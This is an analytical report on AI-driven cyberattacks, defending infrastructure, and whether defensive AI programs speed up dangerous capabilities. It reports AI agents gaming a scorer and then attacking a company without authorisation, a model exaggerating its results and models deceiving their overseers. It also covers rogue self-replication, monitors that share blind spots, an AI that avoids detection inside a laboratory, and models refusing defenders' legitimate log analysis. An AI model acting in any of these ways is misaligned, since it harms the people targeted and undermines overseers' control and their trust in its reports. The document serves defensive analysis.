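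Sending a specialist to each of the 170,000 American water systems for a week would take about 3,800 years of work, assuming each specialist made 45 visits a year. At $150,000 per specialist per year, this would cost about $570 million, which fits the foundation's view that such programs need hundreds of millions of dollars. Recruitment may be the larger obstacle, since finishing in one year would require more than seven times as many people as the federal Tech Force had at work in November.

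The vaccine comparison also understates the difficulty, because a tool that works in one plant needs fresh tests in the next, while the same vaccine works in most people. And operators can turn down help. A bill in Congress would create an independent body to write binding security rules for water systems, with penalties of up to $25,000 a day. The bill would exempt systems serving fewer than about 3,300 people, which would spare small towns fines they couldn't pay but leave tens of thousands of systems with only voluntary advice.

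### The CSIS strategy

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out a plan for the whole economy in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*. It urges organisations to use the strongest AI models to find and patch their security flaws, ideally within a few months. AI systems would then watch their networks constantly and help repair new weaknesses as they appeared.

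CSIS says more than Ee and Kraprayoon about who should have the authority and the money. It proposes that Congress require or reward this work and pay for some of it at small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects. The Treasury's clearinghouse would coordinate the early repairs. CISA would design a better system for tracking break-ins, and a new federally funded research centre would manage the data, so that one power company could learn from an attack on another. The government would also set security standards for the software it buys.

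Ee and Kraprayoon explain more clearly than CSIS how a tool gets from an AI company into a working plant, so their plan fits operational technology better. CSIS's deadline of a few months is unrealistic for a utility that has to wait half a year for an outage. CSIS acknowledges that old industrial systems need expensive custom work, and that the best results from AI defence so far come from pilots and controlled settings.

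Constant monitoring suits these systems better than any other part of the CSIS strategy, because software can watch network traffic without stopping a pump. Automatic repair is more dangerous. CSIS warns that attackers can mislead AI defences with false data or hidden instructions, and a misled system with permission to change a controller could do the damage itself. A sensible compromise would be to let the AI raise alarms and cut off outside connections, but require a person to approve any change to the equipment. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the CSIS report, and Google sells AI models and security services, which is a reason to check the report's optimism about AI monitoring against independent trials.

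### Keeping services running without a "patch army"

None of these plans will fix everything in time. At a security conference in August 2026, Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, warned that governments won't have a "patch army" to repair every organisation's vulnerable systems. Nextgov's *AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine* reports that Canadian officials are instead working out which basic services the country must preserve in an extreme disruption, such as three months without the internet. They call the project "Minimum Viable Canada".

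The United States has a similar program, CISA's CI Fortify, which began in May 2026 and helps infrastructure operators plan to keep essential services going during an attack (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). It asks operators to assume that attackers already have some access to their equipment and that outside connections will be unreliable (Crowell & Moring, *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*). Operators should be able to disconnect their equipment from other networks and then restore whatever the attackers damaged. CISA's acting director has said that major disruptions are inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*).

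The July attacks offer some evidence that this can work. Utilities shut down their control computers and sent staff out to run the equipment by hand, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*. Braham also had a tank of stored water to use during the repair. Preparations like these work even when nobody knows which flaw the attacker used.

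But manual operation takes people. Suppose a utility has 20 pumping stations and someone must visit each one every eight hours. If a visit takes half an hour including the drive, the rounds would take 30 hours of work a day, enough to fill four people's ordinary shifts. A utility with two operators couldn't sustain that for long without help from its neighbours. Power grids are even harder to run manually, because operators must balance supply and demand from second to second. Hospitals can switch to paper records, but modern scanners don't work without their computers.

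Disconnecting can also disable the AI defences. A monitoring tool that runs on an AI company's servers stops working as soon as the plant cuts its outside connections, which may be when operators need it most. A smaller open-weight model on a computer inside the plant would keep running, though it would probably miss more. Operators need to know before an attack which of their tools would still work offline, and they could find out by deliberately cutting the connection for one quiet night, with staff already at the pumps.

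## Would these preparations help against an AI acting on its own?

A water plant whose staff can run the pumps by hand is better protected against any attacker. The usefulness of most other preparations depends more on who started the AI, where it runs and what access it already has. In the simplest case, people direct AI agents to attack. An AI might also run on computers that its developer doesn't control. Or a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might be working inside a laboratory or agency that trusts it.

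### Agents under human direction

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude models to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets, and Claude then searched the targets' networks for flaws, broke into some of the networks and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

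The hackers approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to breaking in, but this took little of their time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of human attention. At the midpoints of those ranges, six minutes for every two and a half hours, one person could in principle supervise 25 such operations at once.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Better models have probably reduced this problem since. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and closed the hackers' accounts as it found them. Nobody can do that when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. A catalogue entry for Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse lists 37 groups but doesn't show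 how much of its work each one automated.

### An AI that has got loose

An AI could end up outside its developer's control if someone stole its parameters or left an open-weight model running unattended, or if the model copied itself to outside computers. According to METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", the AI would then have to earn or steal money, obtain compute, and make new copies faster than people shut down the old ones. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale.

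*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, compares two 2025 studies of these abilities and calls the evidence conflicting. In one study, models made working copies of themselves on the machine they were already using. In the other, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), models could do many of the separate tasks, such as setting up rented cloud computers, but struggled to pass identity checks. Neither study showed an AI sustaining itself against realistic obstacles.

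Those models are now several doublings behind on METR's measure. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) describes experiments in which models broke into computers in different places, copying themselves from one to the next. It also warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents on purpose.

Money is still a constraint. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that today's agents typically run on compute that a person provides. Eight rented AI processors, which might be enough to run one large model, cost about $210,000 a year at $3 an hour each. An AI acting on its own would have to earn or steal that much, or take over someone else's processors. Banks and cloud companies can therefore help by checking their customers' identities, though an AI needs only one careless supplier.

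### A misaligned AI inside a laboratory

In February and March 2026, METR examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it robust against determined efforts to stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The companies could withdraw without public notice and redact non-public information, so the assessment depended on their cooperation.

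In July agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no one had asked them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't intend to release. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible test tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

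OpenAI's technical report shows how long people took to understand what was happening.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool flags unusual network activity; staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
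| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect the attack to its own agents |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

The incident is only partial evidence about an AI that an organisation trusts. OpenAI was testing these agents, not relying on them, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The agents were also trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to seize power. But the incident made part of February's *International AI Safety Report 2026* out of date. The report judged that current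 systems couldn't combine the abilities needed for loss of control over long periods in real environments, and these agents combined several of them for days.

### Which preparations work where

| Preparation | People direct the agents | The AI has got loose | A trusted organisation runs the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched software | Fewer ways in | Fewer machines to take over | Little help where the AI already has access |
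| Early access to strong models | Helps while attackers have weaker ones | Helps if the loose model is an older one | No warning, because the threat begins at the frontier |
| Specialists and spare compute | Investigate and repair | Find and remove copies | Help if they can work without the suspect model |
| Faster adoption of AI | Quicker detection | Quicker detection | May give the suspect AI more access |
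| Manual operation | Keeps services running | Keeps services running | Keeps services running |
| Limits on an AI's permissions | Attackers can ignore them | No effect on machines the AI controls | The main protection |

Patching helps somewhat even when an attack begins inside a laboratory, because the AI still has to get into other organisations. In July, though, the agents used flaws that nobody had known about. They also used login details that users had accidentally left on the internet, which patching can't fix.

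A developer's head start over its rivals doesn't help when the dangerous model is its own newest one. OpenAI had never shared the research model behind most of the July attack, so outside defenders couldn't have used it to prepare. Outsiders learned of the ability from the attack itself, so the adaptation buffer hadn't begun in any useful sense.

Hugging Face's response does support other kinds of preparation. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its AI-assisted monitoring raised the first alarm. Staff then tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to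 Chinese open source AI* (2026). They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face concludes that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an attack. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords in the log from reaching an outside company. Vetted access to commercial models could solve the problem of refusals too, but a hospital that applies on the day of the attack may wait two days for a decision.

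### When the defender and the attacker share a model

Suppose a government uses one copy of an AI model to run its networks and another to watch the first for misbehaviour. If training has given the model a bad goal, both copies probably have it, and the monitor may let an attack through. A simple flaw can have the same effect. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of false record, the monitor will probably overlook it too.

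Researchers have reported models deceiving their overseers and protecting other models from deletion, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026). A model that behaved this way would be a poor guard against copies of itself.

Running a monitor more times doesn't solve the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports on a test in which Anthropic ran an AI monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. If each run had had an independent one-in-three chance of catching any given attack, the ten runs together would have missed about one attack instead of 20.

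Different monitors can share blind spots too. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks will get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared flaw, about 5% will get past both, and adding a third monitor with the same flaw will barely reduce that figure.

The risk grows as more organisations rely on the same products. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that dependence on a technology becomes a background condition for future failures, especially in critical infrastructure. Such failures can happen without a hostile AI. When American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, any defender who relied on that model alone would have lost it overnight.

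### Ways to avoid a shared failure

Buying models from several suppliers protects defenders against one company's outage and, to some extent, against one model's bad goal. But few companies make frontier models, and they use similar data and training methods, so their models may share weaknesses. A second supplier also means another contract, another security review and another tool for staff to learn. When two AI monitors give different results, someone has to find out which is right while the attack continues.

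Simpler tools avoid the flaws of AI models. A rule that blocks every outgoing connection except those on a short list works the same way whatever an AI writes to it. At OpenAI, ordinary security tools raised alarms in June and July. But the agents reached the internet through a flaw in a service they had permission to use, and strict rules also block legitimate work until someone adds an exception.

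Human approval of major actions is the slowest of these safeguards. If an AI defender took 17,000 actions, as the attackers did at Hugging Face, a person who spent five minutes on one in every hundred would need about 14 hours. Checking one in a thousand would take less than an hour and a half. Organisations therefore have to decide in advance which actions are serious enough to wait for a person, such as wiping a hospital's database, which is much harder to reverse than disconnecting a laptop.

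Simons and colleagues see a benefit in some of this delay. People in a group have different knowledge and experience, and the resulting friction helps them notice problems and change course, whereas a group of similar AI agents may carry a bad project through to the end. But a human check works only if the person understands what they are checking. In June, OpenAI's staff traced the alert to agents in the hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.

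### Limits on what an AI can do

Planning for loss of control starts from the assumption that some safeguards will fail. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, sort possible incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. By these definitions, the July attack was probably a deviation.

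Nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model would turn against its users, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on things an organisation can control. If a water plant used an AI to schedule repairs, its operators would first recognise that this is a high-stakes setting, where one failure could cause others. They would then decide which connections the AI needs. It has to read sensor data but may not need a link to the controllers that add chlorine. Finally, they would limit what the AI can do through each connection, for example by letting it propose a repair date but not shut down a pump.

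These limits make the AI less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to weaken them. They warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access that a bad goal or an ordinary malfunction could cause loss of control. They consider it highly unlikely that a society could stay in that state without eventually facing a serious threat.

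Stix and colleagues' conclusion depends on whether the yearly chance of a trigger falls over time. If it stayed at 2%, the chance of at least one trigger in fifty years would be 64%. If it started at 2% and better safeguards cut it by a tenth every year, the total chance would never pass about 18%. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities themselves. They recommend holding the danger off indefinitely with testing, monitoring, permission limits and emergency plans, which amounts to keeping the yearly chance as low as possible.

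### Reporting and shutdown

The July attack shows how incident reporting can help companies connect related events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the public announcement, at first only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and the two companies confirmed that they were investigating related events. Without the announcement, they might have taken much longer to discover this.

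California now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so internal reporting matters just as much. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't realise in early July how significant the agents' communication was.

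Shutting an AI down is hard because a large model runs on many computers at once. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on July 20. By July 23 staff had reported that everything using that family of research models was off, but on July 29 they found and shut down another version. OpenAI was cooperating fully and the models were on its own computers. A government trying to stop an AI acting on its own would have to do the same across many suppliers, some of them abroad.

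Axios reports that OpenAI now requires staff to pause the agents when an AI monitor raises an alarm, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If they are still unsure, they must pause the agents, whereas in June uncertainty let the test continue. An agent taking two actions a second could still take 3,600 in half an hour. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would avoid that delay but leave the decision to machines. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that judgement with hindsight.

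Governments can rehearse too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack. In the second round, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so identifying the attacker became a priority. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once an AI had spread that far.

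They asked for three things to be in place before any real crisis: fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan. An exercise like this can't prove that any of these would work, but it can reveal decisions that haven't been made, such as who may order a cloud company to cut off its customers. Standby expert teams could practise carrying out that order.

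### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the agreement on the Chinese side. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake about who is behind an attack. If the July agents had broken into a Chinese bank, investigators in Beijing would have traced the attack to an American company and might reasonably have suspected the American government.

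The existing channels between the United States and China are too slow for an attack by an AI acting on its own. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* explains that calls on the two countries' defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice. Most of the attack on Hugging Face would have been over by then. Calls can also go unanswered for political reasons, as happened on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

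*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the new channel or what each side would tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries would also share testing methods in their dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

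Even when a channel is well staffed, each side can share only what it knows. American officials couldn't have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents on July 13, because OpenAI didn't connect the agents to the attack until a week later.

### The case that institutions can keep pace

Institutions start with large advantages over an AI acting on its own. They have lawful access to their own machines, far more compute, and the power to freeze bank accounts and seize servers. They can also run many AI agents.

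Defenders don't have to find every copy at once. Suppose each copy of a rogue AI starts a new one every ten days and survives for 20 days before someone removes it. Each copy then leaves two successors, and 100 copies become 3,200 after five generations. If better monitoring cuts the survival time to eight days, each copy leaves an average of 0.8 successors, and 100 copies shrink to about 33 after five generations. Identity checks and patched software also reduce the number of successors by making new copies harder to start.

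An attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence that such preparations would help. Hundreds of coordinated agents, many running a frontier model that nobody outside OpenAI had seen, attacked the company over a weekend. Its staff detected the intrusion within days, removed the attackers and rebuilt the affected machines. They analysed the attack with an open-weight model, so defenders who know their own systems well may not need a model as capable as the attacker's.

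These defences also work regardless of who controls the attacking AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The post argues that such protection, if possible, would reduce the danger from hostile states and power-seeking companies as well as from misaligned AI. Efforts to make the models themselves safe can't protect against a model that obeys a malicious owner.

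### The case that they cannot

The replication example assumes that defenders keep finding copies at a steady rate. They might instead find the poorly hidden copies quickly and miss a few for months, and those few could spread again whenever a new flaw appeared. AI might also improve faster than the defenders' procedures. If METR's trend holds, the length of tasks AI can complete will roughly triple in the six months that a water utility may wait to install one patch.

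Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared. Its staff work with AI every day and have the processors to run a large model themselves. Even so, the agents had taken passwords and private code before anyone stopped them. A town with two water operators would have been much less likely to notice the attack, and attackers can choose to target places like that.

The institutions lose most of their advantages if they have already given a misaligned AI the access it needs. It wouldn't have to break in, pay for compute or pass an identity check. If it also ran the monitoring, the institutions might not notice a problem until it had done damage. The July agents created so much activity that they knocked an internal service offline, which alerted OpenAI's staff. An AI pursuing a longer-term goal would have good reason to avoid attracting attention.

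The pessimistic argument is therefore much stronger for an AI inside a trusted organisation than for one that has to break in from outside. The evidence from July suggests that skilled defenders can contain agents at roughly today's level once they notice them. It is much weaker evidence that defenders will notice them, because the company that knew most about these agents recognised their attack only after the victim had announced it.

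## Do these programs speed up dangerous capabilities?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills, and companies run such tests partly so that defenders know what to expect. Critics worry that defensive programs also speed up dangerous AI in less visible ways. The programs could bring AI companies more money, improve methods of attack, push rival governments to hurry, or lead people to think that slowing down is unnecessary.

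### Money for AI companies

Defenders who pay for AI services help fund the next model. OpenAI's Daybreak program for frontline defenders doesn't have this effect at first, because OpenAI is covering the $1 billion cost itself, but it could add demand later, once utilities depend on the tools.

If every user kept buying at the same rate after the six months of credit, that would bring in $2 billion a year. This is 5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in July 2026, which Sacra, a research firm, puts at $40 billion. Sacra also reports that this revenue grew 35% between the start of July and mid-August, or about 5% a week.

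The amount looks even smaller beside Anthropic's finances. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in three months, to $17 billion that quarter. The increase alone was over five times the whole Daybreak commitment. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

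Defensive demand would speed up AI much only if it became a far larger share of sales or attracted investment that companies couldn't get otherwise. That is possible, since the subsidised programs are only part of the market. OpenAI announced more than 35 partner products and services that use Daybreak models, and banks might eventually spend far more on these than utilities receive in credit. In the short run, though, defensive work may compete with training for processors. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing, which suggests that processors were scarce.

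Defence may have a larger effect by giving companies a reason to build frontier models at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious AI. He also argues that a leading company can pull rivals toward safer practices, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody knows how large this effect has been, but if Anthropic's presence has brought frontier models forward by even a few months, that matters far more than a week of OpenAI's growth.

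### Research that improves attacks

Security exercises make good training material for AI because a computer can check the answers. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. In 2025 Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues turned 658 of these challenges into a training environment called CTF-Dojo. Training models on just 486 successful attempts raised their scores on three hacking benchmarks by up to 11.6 percentage points. Exercises written to teach security can therefore make models better at breaking into software.

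DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge produced similar material, including programs with known flaws and inputs that trigger them. AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they used this material. But the organisers based most of the planted flaws on old ones, and a large company could build its own exercises the same way from public records. Published datasets probably help small developers and makers of open-weight models most. Future organisers could limit that help by publishing the patches and keeping the attack inputs private.

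Models built for defenders may speed up dangerous capabilities more than contests do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber built nearly six times as many working exploits as a general model from a few months earlier, though some of that improvement may reflect general progress. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos learned on its own to find and exploit hidden flaws. A company that trains a model to program well may also make it good at hacking without intending to.

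Defensive research would therefore speed up attacks a lot only if it produced skills that ordinary training in programming didn't, and those skills then reached attackers. It probably speeds up AI progress in general much less than AI companies' own use of AI does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

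The tests themselves are also dangerous. Axios reports that the July agents broke into a second company, Modal Labs. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Companies can keep running the tests and reduce this risk by isolating them better.

### Rival governments

When Xi Jinping gave his New Year's speech in 2018, a popular book on machine learning, *The Master Algorithm*, was on the shelf behind him. Mark Beall, who then worked at the Pentagon, recalls in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) that its leaders took this as a very clear sign of how much was at stake. A rival will probably read more into an American hiring campaign called War Force than those leaders read into a book.

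The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races as a series of reactions. Suppose the United States spends an extra $1 billion on military AI, and each country answers every extra dollar its rival spends with *r* dollars of its own, where *r* is less than 1. The two countries' extra spending adds up to 1/(1 − *r*) billion dollars, which is $1.25 billion if *r* is 0.2 and $5 billion if *r* is 0.8. Nobody has measured *r* for AI, and it could be close to zero if the rival is already buying every processor it can get.

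Whether a defensive program starts a race also depends on what rivals can see. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that countries threaten each other less when they can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A foreign government has little reason to fear a patched water plant, but it can't easily tell whether engineers in a military unit are protecting networks or preparing an attack. Civilian programs are therefore much less likely to start a race than military ones.

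Military adoption can also make later agreements harder to reach. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) warns that there is much less room for restraint once nuclear planners have adopted a model's capabilities.

### Defence as a reason not to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the option to gain time, partly to "develop security measures", but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

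Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, objects to that phrase. He thinks it makes the problem look solvable by ordinary methods, and that no human security measure could contain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Soares in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, replies that security measures help somewhat, and that calling them necessary doesn't imply they are enough.

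Others oppose any pause because of defence. The Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises their view that pausing research is dangerous because defences "need hands-on experience". Critics also doubt that d/acc can keep developers focused on protection. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a LessWrong post, argues that culture alone may not be enough if incentives push people the other way. For example, a company could call its work defensive while building whatever sold best.

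This effect would be large if politicians who might have supported a slowdown accepted defensive programs instead. So far, several leading supporters of defence have asked for a slowdown too. Axios quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that AI development may have to slow to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Alarm over Mythos also led the Trump administration to take a direct part in controlling releases. But these examples are weak evidence about voters or legislators who have thought less about AI. Researchers could test the effect on voters by describing Daybreak to a random half of survey respondents and then asking all of them whether they support a slowdown.

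### Would the capabilities arrive anyway?

Companies that build frontier models help bring about dangerous capabilities, though supporters of defensive programs often reply that these capabilities will arrive whatever defenders do. When OpenAI launched Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, it warned that attacks would become more widespread and sophisticated as models "around the world" improved, and it released GPT-6 Cyber two months later.

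The reply would excuse almost any acceleration, because every company can say the same about the others. If ten companies each bring a dangerous ability forward by one month, each can truthfully say its own contribution is small, but together they bring it forward by ten months.

Defenders also care when an ability arrives, and the history of Mythos shows how hard that is to predict. OpenAI announced a comparable model about seven months after Anthropic did, but without Mythos the extra wait could have been longer or shorter than that. It could have been longer because Anthropic's announcement showed rivals what was possible and gave them a reason to hurry. It could have been shorter if OpenAI had a similar model internally before announcing one.

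Forecasts of the effects of Amodei's latest proposal suggest that people can change when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and he wants a government agency to be able to extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much delay each version would cause.

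| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. In estimating the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. But if the estimates are roughly right, arrival dates depend partly on what companies and governments decide.

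The reply is stronger over longer periods. Buterin notes in *d/acc* that a proposed California law, SB-1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million. Restrictions on expensive models can't hold back a given capability indefinitely, but they might delay it by months, which would give a hospital time to install many patches.

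### Weighing speed against protection

METR's trend gives a rough way to compare the harm from faster AI progress with the benefit of faster adoption. How far a defender falls behind depends only on the age of its model divided by the doubling time. A program that shortens a defender's adoption lag by 10% therefore leaves the defender better off unless it also speeds up AI progress by more than about 11%, which none of the programs described here seems likely to do.

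However, faster progress affects everyone, while a shorter lag helps only the organisations that a program reaches. If a program reaches one organisation in a hundred, the average lag falls by only 0.1%, so speeding up AI by 0.1% cancels the average benefit. The average benefit is larger when a program reaches many organisations through one supplier, such as the maker of a common pump controller. Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare for dangers that a cybersecurity program doesn't address, such as engineered diseases.

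Some defences avoid this trade-off because they don't need stronger models. Buterin's examples include formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, and sandboxing, which confines a program so that a break-in can't easily spread. Neither protects completely, since a specification can omit something important and a sandbox can have flaws. Some of the water-system devices attacked in July had factory passwords, and replacing those requires no AI.

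Defenders can also use older models where those are good enough. A government could use last year's model to list a utility's equipment and reserve the newest one for software that other models have already searched. This would save money and add less to demand for frontier models, though attackers with newer models might still find flaws that the older ones missed.

### Does slowing down help defenders?

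Slower AI progress would make a long adoption lag less harmful. Today, a defender who is a year behind has a model that can handle tasks about a tenth as long as the newest model can. If task length doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, that fraction would rise to about a third. Cutting the lag from twelve months to six would have the same effect, and doing both would raise the fraction to more than half.

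Slowing down does little good, though, if nobody prepares. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can, and he believes even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Buterin similarly thinks a year of urgent, wartime effort can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

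Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and moved some staff to security and monitoring. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many were serious. Under Lifland's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from reassigning staff rather than from slower progress.

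Amodei's waiting period is also compatible with early access for defenders. It covers only the use of a new model to improve later frontier models, so a company could still give the model to vetted hospitals on the first day. The rule is harder to apply inside AI companies. If a new model rewrites a company's training software to fix a security flaw, and the new version also runs faster, someone has to decide whether that breaks the rule.

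Slowing AI development conflicts with preparing defences when only some developers slow down. If American companies paused for three months while foreign makers of open-weight models continued, an eight-month lead would shrink to five months. Attackers using open-weight models could then handle tasks 38% as long as the tasks that defenders' best models could handle, up from 21%. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows down alone falls behind. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a joint pacing framework.

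Lifland wants to go much further than Amodei. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making very capable AI safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China will last. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about how long safety will take, patching software in hospitals and power grids is still worthwhile but does little about the largest danger.

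### Beall's combined strategy

Beall, who told the story about Xi's bookshelf, wants the United States to adopt AI faster while guarding against its dangers. He describes a race with China for economic and military power, and a separate race by all of humanity to prepare for superintelligence in time. He argues that America must win the race with China without causing a disaster in the other.

Beall's strategy is to "protect, promote and prepare". Protection includes export controls, identity checks for people who rent AI processors, infrastructure that can withstand attacks at machine speed, and research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Promotion means removing barriers to military adoption of AI, so that years of work take months. Preparation covers classified tests for loss of control, early warning of dangerous foreign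 programs, and a "grand bargain" with China. Beall would also consider nationalising AI development if it threatened the constitutional order.

This plan partly answers the criticism that adoption speeds up dangerous AI, because it also funds research on controlling AI. But the Pentagon can install software in months, while a treaty may take years, and a government that carries out only the quick parts will speed up AI without the slower safeguards. So far, the United States has made more progress on the quick parts. War Force is recruiting engineers, but the federal center that tests frontier models gets $10 million a year, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $30 billion in today's money. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is still far from a treaty.

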